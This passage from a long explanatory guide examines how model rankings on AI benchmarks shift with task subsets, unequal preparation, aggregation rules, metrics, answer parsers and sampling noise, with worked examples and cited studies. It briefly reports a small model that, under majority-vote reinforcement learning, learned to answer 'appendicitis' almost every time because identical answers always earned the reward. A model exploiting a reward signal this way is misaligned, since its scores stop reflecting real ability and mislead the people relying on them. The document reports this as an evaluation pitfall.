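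The subsets also overlap, so 70 of them amount to far fewer than 70 independent tests. Splitting the tasks into two halves that share no tasks avoids this. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of methods for tables that contain text, has 108 datasets. It estimates a tau of about 0.86 between the rankings on two separate sets of 54, which means that about 7% of the pairs of methods switch order. Rankings can therefore be fairly stable when a benchmark has many tasks.

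When models are nearly tied, it is also easy to push one into first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates the smallest share of tasks on which special training would put a given model first. Models already near the top generally need special training on the fewest tasks. When the top scores are close, a few tasks will decide the winner, even if no one has gamed them. Each re-ranking's margin is therefore worth recording along with its winner.

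### Unequal preparation for the test

Python and documentation tasks favour different models, as expected, but benchmarks for the same skill often rank models differently too. One cause is that some models have been trained more on the type of question a benchmark uses. Developers increasingly train models on data that resembles common test tasks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". They don't regard it as malpractice, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it still distorts comparisons between models.

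Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. To give every model the same preparation, they fine-tuned each one on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

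| Mean Kendall's tau | Models as released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Within mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Within language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks after the fine-tuning. Two benchmarks ranked about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the fine-tuning and about 12% after it. Unequal preparation therefore seems to explain around half of the disagreement in this collection.

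Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by how well each predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. Among base models, this ranking agreed with the later benchmark rankings at a mean tau of 0.78, which is some evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning itself makes the rankings agree, for instance by teaching every model the same habits. For models with instruction training, the mean tau was only 0.51, which they attribute to instruction training making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

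The gain may also be smaller for a typical buyer, who usually chooses among a few strong models of similar quality. The models in the study range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many of the pairs are easy to order once every model has been trained on the format. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than 20% of the models, which may inflate the average slightly.

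Fine-tuning on training questions takes a lot of resources, and many newer benchmarks have none. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer to learn the format. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. It writes 32 responses to each of these questions, and those that match the majority answer are rewarded.

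The model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a correlation of 0.58 before this practice and 0.91 after it. The rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it already agreed closely, and that agreement stayed high. Because practising on the test questions could inflate the scores, Wang and Heckel also let models practise on half of another benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

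The first stage was essential on a medical benchmark. Without it, a small model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because answers that are always the same always match. In the paper's example, the method takes about 6.6 times as much compute as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning. It doesn't suit code generation, where different correct programs rarely match word for word, so the software team choosing a coding model couldn't use it.

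Scores after equal preparation also measure something different from direct scores. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, advises users to choose by direct scores if they will use the model as it is, and by scores after equal preparation if they will fine-tune it on new data. If a model leads only because it was trained on similar questions, its lead is useful to someone whose work consists of such questions but misleading to someone who will adapt the model to something else.

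### Benchmarks that share a label

Benchmarks with the same label can also disagree because they measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. If the labels are accurate, benchmarks that share a label should rank the models similarly and agree more than those with different labels.

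They first set aside eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best model scored hardly better than the middle-ranked one. The other four mainly tested whether a model followed the required answer format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a route with two steps. Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

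Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. A buyer who wants a good reasoner therefore gains little by looking only at benchmarks labelled "reasoning". Safety benchmarks were less consistent. Those for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several aspects that don't necessarily correlate.

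Benchmarks may use multiple choice, compare a written answer with a fixed text, or have a language model judge the answer. Sharing one of these scoring formats predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label did. When Desai and colleagues separated only the model-judged benchmarks from the rest, sharing a label no longer predicted higher agreement. If a chosen model wins on every multiple-choice subset and loses on every model-judged one, the format is a more likely explanation than the subject.

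They also found that some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their labels suggest. Accuracy on BBQ, a social-bias benchmark used in SafetyRepro, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks do than like the other bias benchmarks do. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct response is that the text doesn't contain the answer. A model may pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

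Labels can also hide gaps in coverage. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for finding these gaps. The user describes an intended use in plain words, and a language model writes a few sample test questions for it. The tool then finds similar questions in a collection of about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites and filters out the irrelevant ones. An automatic judge rated 87% of the results relevant for writing functions in Python, but only 10% for the programming language Go. A team that works in Go should probably not choose its model by a general coding score from these benchmarks.

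Diddee and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved questions rank models the same way as a benchmark made for the same use. Because any small set of questions gives an unstable ranking, they first measured how well random samples of the same size from the dedicated benchmark reproduced its full ranking. Only disagreement beyond this baseline suggests that the retrieved questions measure something different. Anyone who re-ranks models on a small subset can use the same kind of baseline.

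The extra disagreement was small for some uses and large for others. Models that led on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to last place on questions about the same religion from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Diddee and colleagues looked through the questions and traced such reversals to changes in format or scoring, a narrower idea of the skill, and a shift between recalling facts and applying them. The comparison used only eight mid-sized models, so the size of any single reversal is uncertain.

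### What a failed subset tells the buyer

When the winner loses on some subsets, the buyer should check which tasks those subsets include or leave out, and read some of the questions. If the win depends on a task the buyer doesn't need, the runner-up may be the better choice. If it depends on a task that matters a lot, the buyer can reasonably keep the winner, but the decision then depends on the quality of that one task, and a bad error in its grading would be enough to change the result.

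There is some evidence that choosing by the most relevant benchmark works better than choosing by an average. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods that stop image and text classifiers from relying on misleading cues. For each of eight test datasets, it picked the method that had won on the most similar other benchmark. On five of the eight, this gave better results than picking the method that did best on average. Eight datasets is a small sample, and the study measured how similar the datasets were instead of relying on their names.

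Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical of choosing benchmarks by similarity. They point out that no benchmark captures an application exactly, and that even benchmarks for the same skill give contradictory results. This is a good argument against trusting a single benchmark because of its label, but a weaker one against reading the questions and giving more weight to those that resemble the work in both subject and format.

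If the chosen model loses only narrowly, and the subsets on which it loses have no task in common, the leading models are probably close to equal. This may well be true of the software team's choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by only two patches, so leaving out any group of issues on which it solved three more than GPT-5 would put GPT-5 ahead. Such a group almost certainly exists even if the two models are equally good, so the team would learn very little from finding one.

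## Re-running the choice with other metrics and aggregation rules

Even when the tasks stay the same, the winner can depend on how the analyst combines the scores. Take three models and three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Average rank | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 60 | 61 | **71.0** | 2.33 | 60 |
| Model B | 74 | 70 | 62 | 68.7 | **1.67** | 62 |
| Model C | 70 | 68 | 72 | 70.0 | 2.00 | **68** |

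A has the highest mean, B has the best average rank, and C has the best score on its weakest task.

Each rule reflects a judgement about what the buyer values. The mean gives a point the same weight on every task, so a strength on one task makes up for a weakness on another. A leads C by 22 points on task 1 and trails it by 8 and 11 on the other two, which leaves A 3 points ahead in total. The mean suits a buyer who will do equal amounts of all three kinds of work and benefits from every extra point.

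Average rank ignores the size of each difference. B's one-point lead over A on task 3 counts as much as A's 18-point lead over B on task 1. This is sensible when the tasks use scales that can't be compared, such as accuracy and a quality grade out of ten, but it discards useful information when the scales are comparable.

The worst-task score suits someone for whom a bad failure on one task cancels out good results on the others, such as a company that will build three products on one model. Using it still means assuming that a score of 60 is equally bad on every task.

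Analysts often try to make tasks comparable by rescaling the scores on each one so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Here, the mean of the rescaled scores is 0.60 for C, 0.42 for B and 0.33 for A, so A, the original winner, comes last. Rescaling gives the 22-point spread on task 1 the same weight as the 10-point spread on task 2. The geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, also puts C first, at 70.0 to A's 69.6. A written list that specifies only "the average" therefore leaves the analyst several rules to choose from.

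The same choice arises inside a single benchmark. The software team can take the pass rate over all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which gives projects with many issues more weight, or average the pass rates of the 12 projects.

### How a losing candidate can change the winner

Some reversals come from the aggregation rule and give no information about the models. Suppose three tasks rank three models in the order X, Y, Z, and two tasks rank them Y, Z, X.

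| | Average rank with Z | Average rank without Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.8 | **1.4** |
| Y | **1.6** | 1.6 |
| Z | 2.6 | – |

Y wins when all three models are ranked, but removing Z makes X the winner, even though Z comes last overall and loses to Y on all five tasks. Z ranks between Y and X on two tasks, so including it widens Y's lead over X on those tasks from one place to two. X beats Y on the other three tasks with or without Z.

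Some leaderboards report a model's "mean win rate", the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins across all tasks. If every model has a score on every task and there are no ties, this gives the same order as average rank, so it has the same weakness.

Each model's plain mean depends only on its own scores, so adding a candidate doesn't change the order of the others. Rescaling the scores makes that order depend on which candidates are included. In the first example, adding a fourth model with scores of 69, 20 and 22, the lowest on every task, makes the ranges on tasks 2 and 3 much wider. The rescaled differences between A, B and C on those tasks therefore shrink. The rescaled means become 0.86 for A and 0.67 for both B and C, so first place moves from C to A.

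A check that uses ranks, win rates or rescaled scores should therefore also include recomputing the winner with each losing candidate removed in turn. This requires no new data. If the winner changes, the choice depends partly on which other candidates were on the list.

### Arrow's theorem

No rule based only on rankings can avoid this problem entirely. For example, if A's score on task 3 of the first example were 63 instead of 61, the rankings on the three tasks would be A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. All three models would have an average rank of 2, and the pairwise comparisons would form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A on two tasks each.

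Suppose a rule picks A as the winner. C beats A on two of the three tasks, so if B is removed, any rule that follows the majority when two models remain must switch to C. If the rule had picked B, removing C would make A the winner, and if it had picked C, removing A would make B the winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general version of this around 1950. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate it for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. No rule that turns task rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

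- No single task decides the whole ranking regardless of the others.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Average rank fails the third condition, as the example with Z shows. The theorem does not establish how often a failure will occur in practice, and it does not cover rules like the mean that use the size of the differences. But to use the mean, someone has to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another.

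### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt wanted to know how serious these problems are on real benchmarks, so they defined two measures. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. With n tasks and m models, add up each model's ranks over the tasks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

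The diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are random. In the example with X, Y and Z, the rank totals are 9, 8 and 13, S is 14 and the diversity is 0.72.

Sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that a search can produce without changing the models' order on any task. For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt consider replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task by the same factor. If half the answers to task 1 in the first example were random, A's lead over C on that task would fall from 22 points to 11. That is less than the 19 points A loses to C elsewhere, and C would have the highest mean. For benchmarks that use win rates, they start with the top 20% of models and add whichever weaker models change the order most.

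They label their measure of change tau, but it is a reversal rate. The results for three benchmarks that average scores show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Worst reversal rate | Largest move by one model, as a share of the longest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE (its predecessor) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

Among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, the reversal rate was 0.54. That is equivalent to a Kendall's tau of −0.08, about what unrelated rankings would give, and one model moved about 85 places. Diversity and the worst reversal rate had a correlation of 0.96 among benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 among those that use win rates. On one benchmark of image generators, adding weaker models reversed 40% of the pairs among the top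 five or so.

Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. If all tasks agree, changing their influence can't alter the order, and the more they disagree, the more the order can change. The changes also aren't always as irrelevant as the name suggests. The main test could randomise 99% or more of a task's answers, which almost removes the task, and that matters to a buyer who needs it. When the search had to leave at least half of each task's answers intact, the worst reversal rate on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 0.13, although one model still moved 45% of the longest possible distance.

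So these figures show how far someone could push a ranking, not how far it usually moves. They are also no reason to prefer a uniform benchmark. One task copied a hundred times would produce a perfectly stable ranking, but a buyer would learn about only one kind of work from it. Readers can compute the two numbers for a different benchmark with *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package from Social Foundations of Computation.

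### Voting rules as a remedy

Several researchers have proposed replacing the mean with rules from voting theory. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) object to the mean because a metric with a large scale can dominate it. They favour the Kemeny consensus, the overall ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the task rankings.

In the example with X, Y and Z, the order X-Y-Z has four disagreements in total, Y-X-Z has five and Y-Z-X has six. The Kemeny consensus therefore puts X first, with or without Z. But finding it takes too long when there are many models, so Colombo and colleagues approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each model's ranks. This gives the same order as average rank, so it puts Y first. A buyer with few candidates doesn't need the approximation, since a computer can try all 120 possible orders of five models.

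On GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME (a multilingual benchmark), Borda and the mean gave the same winner, and the tau between their rankings was 0.92, 0.91 and 0.82. The two rules disagreed more when Colombo and colleagues started from the scores on individual texts in nine datasets of generated language. They compared the mean with two versions of Borda, one that pooled the rankings from all texts and metrics and one that made a ranking for each metric before combining them. The three procedures gave three different winners on eight of the nine datasets, and tau between any two of them ranged from −0.15 to 0.52. Tau between the two versions of Borda was often near zero, which is oddly low for procedures that start from the same ranks, so these figures should be read with some caution.

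Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, offer eight rules and advise users to choose by what they value:

| Rule | Who wins | What it values |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | the model with the most first places | being the best at something |
| Borda | the model with the best average rank | every place, equally |
| Dowdall | as Borda, but a first place earns 1, a second 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on | high places most |
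| Threshold | the model with the fewest last places | avoiding weak spots |
| Baldwin | the last model left after repeatedly removing the one with the lowest Borda score | strength against serious rivals |
| Condorcet | the model that beats every other on more tasks than it loses, if one exists | winning each head-to-head comparison |
| Copeland | the model with the most head-to-head wins minus losses | beating many rivals |
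| Minimax | the model whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest | not losing badly to anyone |

In the original example with A, B and C, B wins under seven of these rules, and plurality gives a three-way tie. An analyst who added all eight to the list would report that A wins outright under none of them. That would be misleading, because all eight ignore the size of the differences, and the argument for A depends on one large difference. The eight rules therefore belong in a single group of alternatives.

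Rofin and colleagues also measured how often adding a model to a leaderboard reorders the models already there. They began with two random models, added the others one at a time and repeated this 50 times. On GLUE, with 30 models, an average of 9.1 additions changed the existing order under Dowdall, 8.0 under Borda and 2.8 under Copeland. On SuperGLUE, with 22 models, the averages were 4.2, 5.4 and 0.9. Under the mean, the number was necessarily zero. Minimax and plurality also caused fewer reorderings than Borda, but they left most models tied, so there was less order to change. Copeland therefore seems the best of these rules for a buyer who wants to use only ranks.

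The aggregation rule can affect whether models rank above people, as well as the order of similar models. On GLUE, the human baseline (the score of people who took the same tests) was 15th by the mean but second by plurality. On SuperGLUE, Copeland, plurality and Dowdall all put the human baseline first.

Rofin and colleagues show how to look for task weights that would make a given model the Condorcet winner. Such weights existed for 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE. One of them, T5, wins if two of the tasks share all the weight. If no weights make a candidate win, the buyer can probably drop it. If some do, the buyer can check whether they resemble the tasks' importance in the intended use.

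LMArena builds its leaderboard from users' votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model one quality score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. A newer proposal, *Pluralistic Leaderboards* by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example with 100 users, of whom 60 rank six models from a (best) to f (worst) and 40 rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c on top, so the top three are the models those 40 users like least.

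The proposed remedy is a condition called local stability, which a list of the top k models meets if no more than 1/k of the users prefer any one model outside the list to every model on it. In simulations with 20 models and users based on LMArena data, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed this condition for the top four and top five when users who wrote the same category of prompt mostly agreed. The two new methods met it for lists of every length.

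The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a shortlist of k models, the share of users it allows to prefer another model is at least 16/k, so it rules out nothing until the list has more than 16 models. For k = 1, even the exact condition is empty, because it only requires that no more than all of the users prefer another model. The methods of Haghtalab and colleagues also require choosing which pairs each user compares, so they can't re-rank a finished table of votes. They are better suited to a company that wants to offer its staff several models than to one that has to pick a single winner.

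### Small changes to a metric

Changing even one detail of a metric can also change the winner. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) re-ranked the entries to 56 competition tasks from 2015. In each task, programs had to mark a structure such as an organ or a tumour in medical images.

The Hausdorff distance, a common metric, measures how far each point on either boundary is from the other boundary and takes the maximum. A variant takes the 95th percentile instead. If a program outlines a liver almost perfectly but leaves one stray speck far away, its score is terrible on the original metric but barely changes on the variant. In one task, the program ranked last of ten by the original metric ranked first by the variant. The choice between the two metrics depends on whether stray specks matter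 to the doctor, so someone has to decide that first.

The rankings also depended on how results were summarised over many images. Switching from the mean to the median, or ranking the programs on each image before averaging, changed the rank of almost every team in some tasks. Four tasks had outlines from several experts, which allowed 13 comparisons of rankings based on different experts' outlines. The effect of changing the expert depended on the metric. The ranking changed in 2 of the 13 comparisons with the Dice coefficient, in 6 with the Hausdorff distance and in 8 with its variant.

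Teams could manipulate their ranking by withholding results, because several competitions ignored missing results when averaging. Maier-Hein and colleagues calculated that 25% of the 419 losing entries would have won on mean Dice score if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way. Someone re-ranking language models should likewise check whether a crash, a refusal or a timeout counts as a failure or is left out of the average.

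Metrics that share a name can also rank candidates differently. Hirling, Tasnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Segmentation metric misinterpretations in bioimage analysis*, found 11 definitions of "average precision" and "mean average precision" in published work, and re-scored the entries to three competitions with several of them. Averaging image by image gave notably different results from pooling all the objects. Two definitions whose scores had a correlation of 0.99 could still rank some entries several places apart. One competition had 2,263 submissions, many presumably with similar scores, so a shift of a few places there means little unless it happens at the top.

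### How the grader reads the answers

Before a metric can score an answer, software has to find the answer in the model's output and match it with a reference answer. In *RankShift*, Afolabi and Lee (2026) compared the effect of this step with the effect of the metric. They ran 16 models on the 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench, a benchmark for document parsing, in which a model turns an image of a page into structured text.

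The benchmark stores the reference answer for each page both as JSON, a structured list of labelled text blocks, and as Markdown, plain text with simple formatting marks. The grader can match each segment of the model's output with a segment of the reference, or treat the whole page as one string.

| What changes | Kendall's tau between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Metric (three pairs) | 0.70, 0.77, 0.87 |
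| Method of matching, same reference format (six pairs) | 0.55 to 0.82 |
| Reference format, whole page as one string | 0.77 |
| Reference format, matched segment by segment (two methods) | 0.40, 0.30 |
| Type of page (36 pairs) | 0.48 on average |
| Page layout (10 pairs) | 0.49 on average |
| Scanned copies of the same pages | 0.80 |

Afolabi and Lee summarise this as a mean tau of about 0.78 when the metric changes and 0.33 when the reference format changes under segment-level matching. The second figure averages four pairs, two of which also change the matching method. Changing only the format gives the 0.40 and 0.30 in the table, which doesn't alter the conclusion. With only 16 models, the bootstrap intervals around both figures are wide and extend slightly below zero.

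The format matters so much because the two references are divided differently. The Markdown version merges, omits and rewrites some blocks, while scoring against the JSON file leaves out 11 categories of text. A correct segment can score close to zero if the grader pairs it with the wrong piece of the reference. GLM-OCR ranked 2nd under one combination of format and matching method and 13th under another, while RolmOCR rose from 14th to 5th. Afolabi and Lee don't claim that either ranking is wrong.

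The "most stable" label for the choice of metric applies to the whole ranking but not to first place. The model dots.ocr ranks first by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the output into the reference, but Youtu-Parsing ranks first by both BLEU and METEOR, two metrics based on matching words and phrases. Winner retention is therefore zero for the choice of metric, even though this dimension has the highest agreement. On the scanned pages, where tau is 0.80, dots.ocr falls to sixth.

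All three metrics measure how closely two texts match, using the same matched segments. A different kind of metric, such as tests of whether each table came out correctly, might change the ranking much more. The study therefore shows only that three similar metrics agree fairly well, which doesn't establish that the choice of metric matters little.

Alzahrani and colleagues had already found this kind of dependence in multiple-choice tests. Their paper *When Benchmarks Are Targets* (2024) showed that changing the order of the answer options, or the way of selecting the model's answer, could substantially alter language model leaderboards, even though neither change makes a question harder for someone who knows the answer.

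Sometimes the grader is wrong. The Open LLM Leaderboard included 1,324 difficult mathematics problems, and its software looked for a fixed closing sentence that began "Final answer is". It marked a correct answer as wrong if the model introduced it differently, and it could not handle many sets, matrices and intervals. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes had noted a suspicious gap between the mathematics scores of two versions of the same model.

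Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, replaced the software that read the models' answers and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. According to its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the models solved 61 more problems on average, a rise of 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old software couldn't read. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely. In the overall ranking, some models rose 200 places or more, but the top four stayed the same. The re-evaluation might therefore have forced a buyer who had picked the leader in mathematics to choose again, but not one who had picked the overall leader.

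The new ranking corrects the old one, so the two shouldn't be weighed equally as reasonable alternatives. When a re-ranking uncovers a broken grader, the analyst should fix the grader, repeat the original choice with the corrected scores, and then restart the check. The old score did measure whether a model gives correct answers in a required format. That could matter to a buyer whose software expects a fixed format, though probably not the one this leaderboard required.

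### Which changes move rankings most

In RankShift, the reference format and the type of page moved the ranking much more than the metric did. That order of importance does not seem to hold elsewhere. In the medical competitions, a small change in one distance metric moved last place to first. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* found that the performance measure mattered considerably more than the aggregation method, while in the OECD's technology index the aggregation method mattered most. Afolabi and Lee cite Kendiukhov's 2026 study of gene network benchmarks, in which reversal rates ranged from 0% to 32.1% across four parts of the evaluation. They say nobody has tested whether the order they found holds on other document benchmarks.

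Studies can disagree about the same change on the same benchmark. For the switch from the mean to Borda on SuperGLUE, Colombo and colleagues report a tau of 0.91, while Rofin and colleagues report 0.24. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because the lower one is hard to reconcile with Rofin and colleagues' other results. In those results, the mean and Borda shared all of the top five systems, six of the top seven and all of the bottom seven. With 22 systems, these overlaps alone imply a tau of about 0.4 or more.

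A simple calculation explains why no general order should be expected. Suppose A leads B by g points, and a change in the evaluation raises their scores by d_A and d_B. B overtakes A only if

d_B − d_A > g.

As with the 24-point drop that METR found, a change's effect on the ranking depends on how unevenly it affects the candidates, compared with the gaps between them, rather than on its size alone. Changing the answer parser has little effect if the models all write their answers in the same way, and changing the aggregation rule has little effect if the gaps between models are similar on every task.

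Before running anything expensive, the buyer can often spot this unevenness by reading 20 or 30 outputs from each leading candidate to see whether one formats its answers differently, refuses more often or writes much longer answers. If one does, the list should include alternatives that treat that difference in another way, because they are the most likely to change the winner. Trying another aggregation rule requires only the table of scores, but trying a new metric or parser requires the models' saved answers, so the buyer should keep these or request them from whoever ran the benchmark.

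## Telling sampling noise from dependence on the metric

Two metrics can rank the same candidates differently even if they measure the same quality, because each score comes from a limited number of test items. In the software team's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 63 patches to 61 on 95 issues. The published totals don't show which issues each model solved, but suppose that Sonnet alone solved 11 and GPT-5 alone solved 9. The standard error of Sonnet's lead, meaning its typical chance error, is then about √(11 + 9) issues, or 4.7 percentage points, which is more than twice the 2.1-point lead. Even if 2.1 points were the true lead, GPT-5 would come out ahead on about one in three fresh sets of 95 similar issues, so two such sets would produce opposite orders roughly four times in nine.

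Sonnet's lead isn't convincing, however the issues split between the models. Even in the best case for Sonnet, where the models differed on only two issues and it won both, one model or the other would win both by chance half the time.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates chance error by drawing new samples from the test items at hand, as if they were the whole supply of possible items. The paired version keeps all the scores on an item together:

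1. Make a table with one row per test item. Each row holds every candidate's score on that item under both metrics.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Rank the candidates on the drawn rows under each metric. Record both winners, the reversal rate between the two rankings, and each candidate's lead over the others.
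4. Repeat this a few thousand times.
5. For a noise baseline, make two separate draws, rank the candidates by the proxy metric on both, and record the reversal rate between those two rankings. Repeat this too.

The analyst then compares the baseline with the reversal rate between the two metrics on the full test. If the proxy metric alone typically reverses 15% of pairs from one draw to the next, a 16% reversal rate between the two metrics gives no reason to think that the choice of metric matters, but a 40% rate would. If the alternative metric has fewer items or noisier scores, it needs its own baseline, and the larger baseline is the safer comparison.

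This baseline suits an alternative with different test items. When both metrics score the same answers to the same items, they share the luck of the draw, and chance alone produces less disagreement than the baseline suggests. Exceeding it is then strong evidence, but staying below it settles little, so the analyst should look at the leads from step 3. Suppose two models each attempt 200 issues, and both the tests and a code review give a pass or a fail:

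| Metric | Only A passes | Only B passes | A's lead | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 12 | 8 | +4 | −5 to +13 |
| Code review | 10 | 30 | −20 | −32 to −8 |

A's lead differs by 24 issues between the metrics. If their errors are independent, the 95% range for that difference is about 9 to 39, so the metric does affect the lead. But the data don't establish that the true order reverses, because A may not really be ahead on the tests. To establish a reversal, the ranges for A's lead under the two metrics would have to exclude zero on opposite sides. The buyer can still act on this result, since B is clearly better in review and not clearly worse on tests.

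Keeping the rows whole matters because hard items tend to be hard for every model. A draw with many hard items lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. A paired test can therefore reliably order two systems whose separate error ranges overlap, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out. That leaderboard study also reports that the opposite was more common in its results, with separate ranges that didn't overlap but no reliable difference in the paired test. This is odd, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, so ordinary intervals that don't overlap imply a difference at the same confidence level. Perhaps the paired tests there used a stricter threshold.

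The choice of paired test probably matters much less than pairing the scores at all. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four paired tests to seven pairs of models with scores within two points of each other. For six pairs, none of the tests found a reliable difference. For the seventh, one test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

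Resampling items measures only the variation that comes from which items are in the test. Measuring the variation between runs of the same model requires running it repeatedly. Resampling also can't detect leaked questions.

### Ties and the winner's luck

The ordinary bootstrap also fails when candidates are nearly equal. Suppose two models are equally good, but one leads by one standard error by chance. On a fresh test, each would win half the time. But the bootstrap resamples data that already contain the lead, so the leading model wins about 84% of the resamples.

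Xu and colleagues therefore used samples smaller than the benchmark, which make chance error larger relative to the observed lead. In the example of two equal models, drawing 268 of 500 tasks lowers the lucky model's share to about 77%, still far from 50%. Their proof that the method works applies as the number of tasks grows without limit.

They also estimated how much of the winner's score is due to luck. For the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. To test their correction, they chose the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score fell by 2.4 points on average, and the correction cut this error to 0.7. The original winner's lead should therefore shrink somewhat under an independent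 alternative metric.

### Which candidates could be the best

It isn't enough to test the winner against the runner-up, because with many candidates the real best may be in fifth or tenth place. Multiple comparisons with the best is a method that returns every candidate that could plausibly be the best. One version treats each candidate like this:

1. Find the largest margin by which any rival beats it on the full test.
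2. In each bootstrap resample, measure how much each rival's margin has grown compared with the full test, and record the largest growth.
3. Find the value that 95% of these recorded figures stay below. Drop the candidate if its margin from step 1 is larger.

If the threshold is 3.5 points, a candidate that trails the leader by 2 points stays in the set and one that trails by 5 drops out. No rival truly beats the best candidate, so any lead a rival shows over it is chance error. Because the threshold allows for the largest such error across all rivals, the true best candidate stays in the set about 95% of the time.

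*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, applied the method to data calibrated to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was the true best in 0 to 58% of resamples. The 95% sets contained the true best at least 95% of the time, but they held 8 to 35 models. A set of 35 means that the test has too few questions to rule out any of those models, which may still differ in quality.

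The size of such a group also depends on how much certainty the analyst requires. Xu and colleagues, who used a different method, found a leading tier of 13 models on SWE-bench Verified using intervals that cover 80% of the resampled ranks. The tier grows to 24 models at 95% and 29 at 99%.

Some leaderboards have a clear leader. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports 1,000 bootstrap trials on each of two leaderboards for search systems. The top system on each never fell below third place. One reason is probably the large number of test items, since the public document leaderboard has 5,793 queries.

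The analyst can compute one set for the proxy metric and one for the alternative. If the sets have no candidate in common, the best candidate very likely depends on the metric. Each set can miss the true best candidate under its metric 5% of the time, so the joint confidence is at least 90%. If the sets overlap, the same candidate could be best under both metrics, and the candidates in the overlap are a natural shortlist. Two large sets will almost always overlap, though, so an overlap between them isn't evidence that the metrics agree.

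### Rank intervals

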